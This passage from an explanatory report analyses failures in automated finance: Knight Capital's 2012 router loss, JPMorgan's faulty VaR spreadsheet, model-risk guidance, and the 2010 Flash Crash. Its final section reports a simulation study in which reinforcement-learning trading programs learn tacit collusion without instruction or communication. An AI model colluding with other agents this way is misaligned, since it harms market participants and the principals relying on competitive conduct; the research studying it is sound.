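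Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, quote the same sentence and place Knight in an older dispute about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. He argued that these accidents often happen without any human error. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, reply that good management can keep even dangerous systems safe for long periods. Min and Borch find Perrow's two conditions throughout automated markets but recommend high-reliability practices to trading firms, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's.

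The facts partly support both sides. Tight coupling explains why people could not keep up with a router that made almost 1,500 trades a second. But the accident was hardly inevitable, since several ordinary precautions would probably have prevented it or kept it small.

### What could have prevented it

The SEC named several such precautions. A second technician checking the installation could have spotted the missed server. If Knight had monitored the 97 e-mails, staff could have found the fault before the market opened. If a written rule had required a retest in 2005, Knight could have discovered that Power Peg no longer counted executed shares. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

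Each of these is a corrected-input test at a different boundary, except the comparison of orders, which would have caught the error after it occurred. Any one of them might have been enough, so the test cannot identify a single cause, and people disagree about which was the main one. The SEC's press release describes "two critical technology missteps", in 2005 and 2012. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the finance blogger J.R. Varma counts three, the first in 2003, when Knight left usable code on its servers after it had stopped needing it. Varma considers the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure and the unchecked installation in 2012 perhaps the least serious.

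The precautions also differ in how much they depend on people paying attention. A second technician might have missed the same server. People received the e-mails and ignored them, and ten years later a Citigroup trader clicked past 711 warnings. The SEC wrote only that these steps "could have" helped. An automatic check comparing shares traded with shares ordered would have been more dependable. The shares traded for a parent order should never exceed the shares ordered, and a router that averaged 18,900 trades for each small customer order would have broken that rule almost at once. The check would also have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server.

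Varma thinks this demand on the router is unreasonable because Knight had controls in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, and programmers do not normally repeat such checks in code that only other code calls. Varma compares it to asking every routine in a program to check the user's password again. That is a fair objection to checking incoming orders twice, but the incoming orders were correct. The SEC's example concerned the orders SMARS sent out, which the password analogy does not address.

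Knight's controls protected it mainly against errors that arose before orders reached its router. Its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally all checked for erroneous orders before that point. One control did apply to the child orders. It limited how far their price could stray from the market price at the time the parent order arrived, but it did not limit their quantity. It also did not cover orders that came in before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had. Knight's 2011 review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviewers did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

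An earlier loss could have prompted that question. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend, using made-up data. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, and its software generated price quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. This was much closer to an amplified error, because the software would have produced sound quotes from real data, and a human dealer using the test data would have quoted bad prices too.

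Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery list. These were sensible repairs for that desk, but the firm did not consider whether it could block erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight had limited itself to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring". The errors of 2011 and 2012 began in different ways, but a general check on outgoing orders might have reduced both losses.

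All this reasoning benefits from hindsight. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw objects to explaining the accident by listing what Knight's employees failed to do. He quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that such lists replace the situation people were in with one built from facts known only afterwards. For example, the phrase "Power Peg disabled" in the e-mails looks like an obvious clue to anyone who knows the outcome, but that morning it was a routine message about a function Knight had abandoned nine years before, and the wording could even have sounded reassuring.

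Allspaw's objection is strong when the question is why the technician missed the server or why nobody read the e-mails, because the SEC's counterfactuals do not explain either. They can still show where a check would have interrupted the sequence, which a firm needs to know when it decides what to build. Some of the gaps were also visible beforehand. Even without foreseeing the return of Power Peg, Knight could have noticed that its $2 million limit could not stop an order.

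### Whom the SEC held responsible

The SEC charged only the broker-dealer, Knight Capital Americas LLC, and did not name the technician. Its main charge was that Knight had broken the market access rule, which since July 2011 had required brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls against erroneous orders and excessive financial exposure. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

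Under that rule, the violation was Knight's lack of adequate controls, and the SEC dated it from no later than 14 July 2011, more than a year before the accident. On this reasoning, Knight would have been in breach even if the technician had updated all eight servers. The SEC therefore did not need to decide whether a person or a machine had made the error, because a firm must have reasonable protection against both.

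A second charge arose from the trading itself. Many of the router's orders were short sales. American brokers must label short sales and may make them only if they have borrowed the shares or have good reason to think they can. These met neither requirement. The SEC held Knight responsible, although nobody at the firm had chosen to make the sales. It called the violations willful, which in securities law means only that a party knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

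The rule required Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that Joyce had believed he was certifying the controls, but it still counted the defective certificate as a violation by the firm.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 percent of what the accident had cost it. The SEC also censured the firm, ordered it not to break the rules again and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and trading controls.

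Varma suspects that the SEC added a long list of other failings because it would have found it awkward to impose such a penalty for one file that a technician failed to copy. The two failures Varma considers most serious, in 2003 and 2005, came before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010. But the SEC did not have to penalize those failures themselves, because the unused code was still on the servers after the rule took effect and Knight still had no procedure for dealing with it.

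The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that several of the findings, including those on the second technician, the missing retest and the lack of a way to halt the router, resemble the requirements of another regulation, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted and which would not have applied to all brokers. The SEC read such duties into the market access rule, and so extended a firm's responsibility from the orders it sends to the way it installs and maintains its software. In this report's terms, the SEC set the boundary wide enough to include deployment and design.

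The trading loss was a much larger cost, and Knight had to bear nearly all of it. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended letting the other trades stand. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes", as Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported. Some traders on the other side got better prices than they would have without Knight's orders, and others got worse ones.

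Within Knight, most of the cost fell on shareholders, who had no part in running the router. The share price fell 32 percent on the day of the accident and another 63 percent the next day. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for a stake that Advanced Trading puts at 73 percent. Shareholders sued, claiming that Knight had known its controls were deficient. *KCG Pays $13M To End Investors' Suit Over $460M 'Glitch'* (Lipkin, 2015) reports a settlement of $13 million. Knight merged with the trading firm Getco in July 2013, and Joyce resigned the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

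## JPMorgan's faulty risk model and how banks manage model risk

Unlike the programs at Citigroup, Mizuho and Knight, which traded shares themselves, a bank's risk model only produces a figure that people use to decide how much to trade. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Early that year it had adopted a new risk model that showed about half as much risk as the old one, and one of the new model's spreadsheet formulas was wrong.

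The figure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at that level should lose more than $100 million about once a month, but VaR does not measure how large those losses could be.

### The London Whale and the new model

The trades belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Bruno Iksil, who traded for the office in London, held positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), Iksil's positions pushed the office over its VaR limit four days in a row in January 2012. The office responded by switching to a new VaR model on 30 January, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half.

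An analyst in the office had built the model. He had never built a VaR model before, according to the task force that JPMorgan set up to investigate the losses. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's description of the model, which ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets and required someone to copy data from one and paste it into the next. Some instruments traded so rarely that the same price appeared for several days in a row, which made them look less volatile than they were.

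These weaknesses became known while the bank's reviewers were still examining the model. On 23 January the trader who supervised the analyst emailed him to keep up the pressure for approval. The task force found some signs that the reviewers had hurried as a result, and thought they might have been more willing to overlook the flaws. The reviewers approved the model, but the bank later discovered that it had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one. It found the faulty formula only after that decision.

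### How the formula halved volatility

A VaR estimate depends on how much the prices and rates behind a portfolio usually move. JPMorgan's model used hazard rates, which measure how likely a borrower is to default in a given period. The analyst intended to calculate the relative change in each rate by dividing the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead.

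With *a* for the old rate and *b* for the new one, the two calculations are:

intended change = (*b* − *a*) ÷ ((*a* + *b*) ÷ 2) = 2(*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

spreadsheet's change = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The spreadsheet's result is always exactly half the intended one. Four days of invented rates show the effect on volatility, measured here as the standard deviation of daily changes.

| Hazard rate | Intended change | Spreadsheet's change |
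|---|---|---|
| 2.00% to 2.10% | +4.88% | +2.44% |
| 2.10% to 2.02% | −3.88% | −1.94% |
| 2.02% to 2.06% | +1.96% | +0.98% |
| 2.06% to 2.00% | −2.96% | −1.48% |
| Standard deviation | 4.14% | 2.07% |

Suppose a position loses $10 million whenever the hazard rate rises by 1 percent of its own value. If the changes follow a bell curve, the loss will exceed 1.645 standard deviations on one day in twenty. The correct VaR is 1.645 × 4.14 × $10 million, or about $68 million, but the spreadsheet gives $34 million.

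The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not determine how much this had lowered the portfolio's VaR. It also did not know when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument.

That uncertainty matters when positions offset one another. Suppose one position loses $20 million on a bad day and its hedge gains $18 million, for a net loss of $2 million. If the formula halves both movements, the net loss appears to be $1 million. If it halves only the hedge's gain, the net loss appears to be $11 million, so the same mistake makes the risk look far too high.

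The formula may not explain the whole drop in January. The Chief Investment Office had wanted a new model because it considered the old one too cautious, so even a correct version might have given a lower figure.

### The false figure and the loss

The false risk figure was an originated error if human input means only the market data and the records of the bank's holdings, because an analyst who followed the intended method by hand would have divided by the average. If human input also includes design, the formula counts as well, and the spreadsheet amplified a slip by repeating it for every rate it processed. "Amplified" fits better here than it did at Knight. A clerk given this formula would probably have applied it without suspicion, because a change of 2.44 percent looks as plausible as one of 4.88 percent.

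The VaR error did not cause the $6.2 billion loss by itself, because the bank lost the money on trades. The word "partly" in Business Insider's headline is therefore more accurate than the podcast Dear Analyst's phrase "The $6.2B Excel error", which suggests that a correct formula would have prevented the loss.

One can apply the corrected-input test to the loss by treating the VaR figure as the input to the managers' decisions and asking what they would have done with a correct one. In January, the office changed the old model after it had shown the office over its limit for four days, which is some evidence of how the managers would have responded.

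Other warnings also had little effect. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the office had broken its risk limits hundreds of times in the first four months of 2012. The portfolio roughly tripled in size during the first quarter. In April, journalists asked whether Iksil's bets were exposing the bank to more risk instead of protecting it. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed the matter on 13 April as a "tempest in a teapot", although the strategy had by then lost more than $1 billion.

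A correct VaR figure would therefore probably not have prevented the loss by itself. The office would have stayed close to its limit or over it, and a senior manager would have had to keep approving the excess or order the traders to cut their positions. The false figure contributed to the loss by removing the need for that choice, but people decided to keep enlarging the position, and there is no reliable way to divide the $6.2 billion between the model's error and their decisions.

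JPMorgan also let the office that had broken the limit propose a new way of measuring whether it had done so. A correct formula would not have removed this conflict of interest, so even a well-built model would have needed a reviewer willing to ask why the office wanted it that month.

### Model error and misuse in the 2011 guidance

On 14 January 2013 JPMorgan agreed to consent orders over the losses with two of its regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. JPMorgan told investors that many of the actions the orders required matched its own task force's recommendations. The same two regulators had published guidance on model risk in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office changed its model. Bankers know the guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

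SR 11-7 named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors that make its output inaccurate for its intended purpose. People may also use a model wrongly, for example on a product or in a market it wasn't designed for. Even a sound model can cause losses if its users don't understand its limits.

A model error resembles an error the system created itself if the pipeline boundary is drawn at the point of use. But SR 11-7 counted mistakes at any stage from design to implementation as model errors, including a programmer's slip, whether a person or a machine had introduced them. The mistake in JPMorgan's formula was a model error wherever the boundary is drawn.

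Misuse corresponds less well to amplification because the mistake is in choosing or trusting the machine, not in the instruction it carries out. A bank examiner could attribute the loan office's yen losses to misuse, since the manager overlooked the supplier's warning, but the losses count as an amplified error only if the boundary between human and machine error is drawn at design.

The mistyped loan threshold is the clearest example of an amplified error, but it does not fit well under either source of model risk. The program worked correctly, and the lender used it for its intended purpose. SR 11-7 would have covered the wrong figure mainly through its requirement that banks check the data they feed into models.

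These mismatches arise because the guidance was meant to help banks prevent losses, and a bank has to guard against a wrong formula whoever is to blame. Distinguishing originated from amplified errors is useful when the bank chooses its checks, because a check that finds one kind can miss the other.

### What each step of validation can catch

Validation is the set of checks a bank uses to decide whether a model works as intended. Its three core parts are conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

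Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its theory, its assumptions and the data used to build it, usually before the bank starts using it. This can help them identify a method that doesn't suit its purpose. They could easily have missed JPMorgan's error, because the method the analyst intended was reasonable and the mistake was in the spreadsheet.

Ongoing monitoring checks that a model still works as markets, products and data change. SR 11-7 made process verification part of this monitoring, which means confirming that code and data feeds work as designed. It also warned that user-built spreadsheets were especially prone to error. A reviewer could have found JPMorgan's mistake by recalculating a single row.

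Monitoring also includes benchmarking, or comparing a model's results with those of another model. JPMorgan had an obvious benchmark in its old model, whose VaR was about twice as high. But a gap between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. The Chief Investment Office already believed that the old figure was too high, so the gap seemed to confirm its view.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. For VaR, this means backtesting, which counts the days when losses exceeded the VaR figure. If VaR is set at the one-day-in-twenty level and daily losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a figure half the correct size on about one day in five. Over 60 trading days, that is about twelve days instead of three. If the bank investigates whenever the count reaches seven, it will detect the halved figure more than 97 percent of the time and raise a false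 alarm over a sound model 3 percent of the time.

Backtesting is slow. Sixty trading days are almost three months, and the office enlarged its portfolio during roughly that period. Backtesting also needs reliable records of gains and losses. JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter results because it had lost confidence in the values traders had assigned to their own positions.

Independent challenge, which the guidance calls "effective challenge", applies to all three parts. People who did not build the model must question it, and they must have enough standing to get it changed. Under SR 11-7 it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). JPMorgan had a separate review group, but pressure from the office that wanted the model may have weakened its scrutiny. Of these checks,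 only challenge can readily extend to what people do with a correct figure, since a reviewer can ask why traders are adding to a position already over its limit.

The loan office shows how the kind of error affects the choice of check.

| Check | Threshold mistyped as 3,500 (amplified) | Yen read as euros (originated) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Misses it, because the design is sound | Finds it if reviewers ask how the program treats currencies |
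| Process verification | Finds it if someone compares the setting with the written policy | Finds it if the test cases include a salary in yen |
| Outcomes analysis | Misses it if the lender studies only repayments | Finds it once the loans go bad |
| Independent challenge | Finds it if someone asks why approvals fell | Finds it if someone asks who the new applicants are |

Outcomes analysis can miss the mistyped threshold because the applicants wrongly refused never receive a loan, so they have no repayment record. The loans the lender does make may perform better than before, so the mistake can look like an improvement. To find it, the lender would have to review some refusals or, at some risk, lend to a sample of the applicants it would normally turn away.

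### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modeling. Orrick reports that banks, especially smaller ones, had been applying the old guidance more rigidly than regulators intended.

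The new text keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but it organizes model risk differently. A bank first considers a model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. It then considers the model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. Inherent risk corresponds roughly to the chance of a model error. Materiality concerns how much a wrong answer would matter, which is different from misuse, but a bank that records a model's purpose will more easily notice when someone uses it for something else.

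The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance. Smaller banks may still find it relevant if they rely heavily on complex models. The guidance is explicitly non-binding, and failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick notes that regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

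The definition of a model is narrower too, and now covers only complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software not based on such theories. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify because it was a statistical model, even though it ran in spreadsheets. But the faulty step was one subtraction and one division, and a bank that listed such a step separately could treat it as outside the guidance. The guidance probably wouldn't cover programs like Knight's order router at all.

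The new guidance gives less attention to several of the checks most relevant to JPMorgan's error. According to Orrick, it no longer discusses VaR backtesting, process verification of computer code or specific benchmarking procedures in detail. Banks can still use all of them, and a large bank would be unwise to stop, but an examiner who finds that a bank has skipped one has less specific text to cite.

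The new guidance also puts less weight on separating reviewers from developers. It says the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience gives this some support, since its separate review group approved the faulty model. But that group apparently fell short by giving way to the office it was reviewing, and reviewers who report to the same managers as the traders would find it even harder to resist.

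Britain's guidance is broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published *SS1/23* in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. *SS1/23* sets out five principles, on model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from model weaknesses. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these don't count as models. A program that only sorts and routes orders could therefore get scrutiny under the British guidance that it would not get under the American guidance.

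### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or to agentic AI, which takes actions to complete a task. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, if they meet the definition of a model.

In April the regulators said they would issue a request for information "in the near future", formally inviting comment on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026 they do not appear to have published it.

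PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers in September that examiners may use.

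On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for artificial intelligence, adopted following an executive order, and does not mean that the systems surpass human ability. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no new requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

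The framework treats some principles of model risk management as potentially useful for these systems, but lets banks adapt how often they validate a system and how independent the reviewers are. This is partly because a generative model can give different answers to the same request, and its supplier may update it after the bank has tested it. A bank would therefore need to repeat its tests and look for rare failures as well as average performance. A VaR formula always gives the same answer for the same data, so one correct check of a row settles whether that row is right.

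The OCC (2026) also writes that AI can "introduce, amplify or modify risk". This resembles the distinction between originated and amplified errors, but it refers to categories of risk, such as credit risk, and doesn't require examiners to decide where a particular error began. The OCC suggests judging a system by the possible consequences of its failure, its authority to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rules-based program that can initiate payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

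## The 2010 Flash Crash and trading programs that go wrong together

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although no news explained the sudden drop. Official investigators described a large sale in a nervous market and many trading programs that mostly worked as designed. The investigators did not blame a mistyped order like Citigroup's, leftover code like Knight's or a wrong formula like JPMorgan's.

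The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, released their joint report at the end of September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) prints an edited version of the report's summary.

### The sale and the fall

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or about $55,000 that day. Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

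At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
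| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 percent, to a low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's system pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

Just before the pause, offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange triggered the pause. It stops trading when a cascade of automatic sell orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2017). For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. Buyers returned, and the price stopped falling.

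Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, are less certain that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the same index arrived later and later from about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the joint report did not treat data delays as the primary cause.

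### How trading volume fed the selling

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold much for long, were among the first to buy the fund's contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, many of them with one another. Each trade added to the volume, even when the buyer did not want to keep the contract. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, which gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to resell.

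A simplified market shows how strong this loop can become. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute, counting the first sale, before it reaches a lasting buyer. Then:

volume this minute = 10,000 + *n* × the program's sales this minute

the program's sales next minute = 0.09 × volume this minute

The program starts by selling 900 contracts a minute, and what happens next depends on *n*.

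| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 | 1,957 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | 5,280 | No limit |

If each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times, its selling rate levels off at 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09*n*) as long as *n* is below about 11. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the program's sales can't exceed one-twelfth of the volume, or 8.3 percent. Because that is below its 9 percent target, the program keeps selling faster until it runs out of contracts.

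The real value of *n* is unknown, because nobody can tell which trades began with the fund's sales. But contracts were certainly circulating, since in the last seconds before the pause the fast firms traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

Other figures suggest that the real loop was weaker than the runaway case. The fast firms traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so total volume was near 420,000. At 9 percent of volume, the program would have sold about 38,000 contracts in those four minutes, but it sold only 35,000 in the whole thirteen minutes before the pause. It must have fallen behind its target when trading was heaviest. This may be partly because it followed the previous minute's volume and partly because about half its orders named a minimum price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen for the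 finding about minimum prices.

The program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes while prices were rising. That is roughly 6,700 a minute, compared with 2,700 while they were falling, so a high selling rate was not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

### Rival accounts of where the error began

The joint report emphasizes the fund's choice of program. The fund had earlier combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours. On 6 May, selling that many took 20 minutes. Aldrich and colleagues support this account with a simulation in which a large, disruptive sale in an already unsettled market is enough to produce a crash.

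On this view, the error began with a person's choice of settings. But a broker selling by hand would have watched the price drop and probably phoned the fund before continuing. The case looks more like a joint error than a purely amplified one, since the instruction was poor and the program lacked a check that most people would supply.

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, defended the instruction, calling the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume, that the fund made less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and that it sold more than half its contracts as the market rallied. CME Group blamed bad news from Europe and urged share markets to adopt trading pauses like its own. If CME Group is right, the error began in the wider market and its rules.

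CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked, and its percentages make the sale look smaller than it was because total volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands. According to the joint report, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those building positions bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts exceeded that gap of 30,000.

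Others suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, using codes that identified the accounts on both sides. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. The researchers also compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, and found no significant change in the relationship between the two while prices were falling.

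This is good evidence that the fast programs, as a group, did not malfunction or suddenly change how they traded, but their usual trading could still have made the crash worse. Even on the three ordinary days, they tended to sell just before the price dropped. They made 55 percent of the sales that used up the last standing offers to buy before the price fell, compared with 34 percent of all sales made against standing offers. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their findings suggest that any error lay in how the programs' normal behavior combined with an exceptionally large sale.

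Five years after the crash, the American regulator CFTC (2015) sued Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, alleging that his trading program had also contributed to it. The program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price level from the next. Sarao did not intend to trade at those prices. The program kept moving the orders to stay a few levels away from the market price, where they gave a false impression of heavy selling. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal.

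On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and modified its orders over 81,000 times. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the orders were worth from $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He accepted a court order to pay about $38.6 million and admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders on 6 May.

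Despite that admission, the crash might have happened without Sarao. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began, though the orders might already have driven buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues found almost no relationship between order imbalances as far from the current price as his and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to such orders.

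If Sarao did cause the crash, it began with a person's deception. Other firms' programs would have responded correctly to false information, much as Knight's quoting software did in 2011 after a desk left test data in it.

### Why the corrected-input test gives no clear answer

The corrected-input test requires a correct input to substitute for the wrong one. The written policy gave the correct value for the mistyped loan threshold, and Citigroup's trader knew that he or she had meant to sell $58 million of shares. The fund's staff, however, intended the 9 percent rate they chose, so there is no other intended value to substitute.

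If the right input was a setting with a price limit, the error appears to be human, because with that limit the program would have stopped or slowed as prices fell, and the crash would probably have been smaller or not have happened. But if 9 percent was an acceptable choice, as CME Group maintained, the input was right and the market failed anyway. The test's result depends on a standard that nobody had written down before the crash.

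The simplified market shows why there was no obvious standard. Selling runs away when the program's share of volume multiplied by *n*, the number of times each contract changes hands, exceeds one. Selling is stable at a 9 percent share if contracts change hands six times. It is also stable at a 5 percent share if they change hands twelve times, leveling off at 1,250 contracts a minute. Combining the 9 percent share with twelve trades per contract makes it run away.

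Changing either number prevents the failure, as in a joint error. But an engineer inspecting the yen-blind loan program could find its fault, while one inspecting the fund's program or a fast firm's program would find that it met its specification. Neither firm could have calculated the product in advance, because the fund did not know how often others would pass its contracts around, and the others did not know the size of its order. The loop is therefore an interaction failure.

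The trading in individual shares that afternoon is a clearer example because it depends less on one's view of the fund. When prices plunged, many firms' programs stopped trading automatically so that staff could check whether the data were wrong, a sensible precaution for any one firm. Some firms were obliged to keep quoting prices and did so with stub quotes, placeholder offers so far from the market price that nobody expects to trade at them. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level.

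With the usual buyers gone, the automatic sell orders went to the best bids left, some of which were stub quotes at a penny. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

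The pauses, the stub quotes and the stop-loss orders all worked as designed. Any of three corrections to the input could have prevented a sale at one cent: telling investors to name a minimum price, telling firms to keep buying in a panic, or forbidding quotes at a penny. Including design in the pipeline doesn't identify a single party at fault either, because no one organization designed the combination. Regulators responded with market-wide rules, including a trial of five-minute trading pauses in any share that moved 10 percent within five minutes.

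### Programs that learn to trade less

People had chosen the rules that the fund's program followed, but in reinforcement learning a program finds its own rule by trying actions and repeating those that are rewarded. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which several such programs traded the same asset. The programs learned to hold back from competing, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate.

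Each simulated trader knows what an asset is worth and can profit by buying it below that value or selling it above. But buying pushes the price up, which reduces everyone's profit. Suppose there are two traders, the asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, and each unit bought raises the price by $1.

| Units bought | Price rise | Profit per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competition) | $8 | $4 | $16 and $16 |
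| 3 and 3 (cartel) | $6 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| 4 and 3 (one breaks ranks) | $7 | $5 | $20 and $15 |

The two do best together by buying three units each, but either can gain in the short run by buying a fourth. Dou and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits had moved from the competitive level toward the cartel's:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

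In the example, an average profit of $17 each would give a score of one-half.

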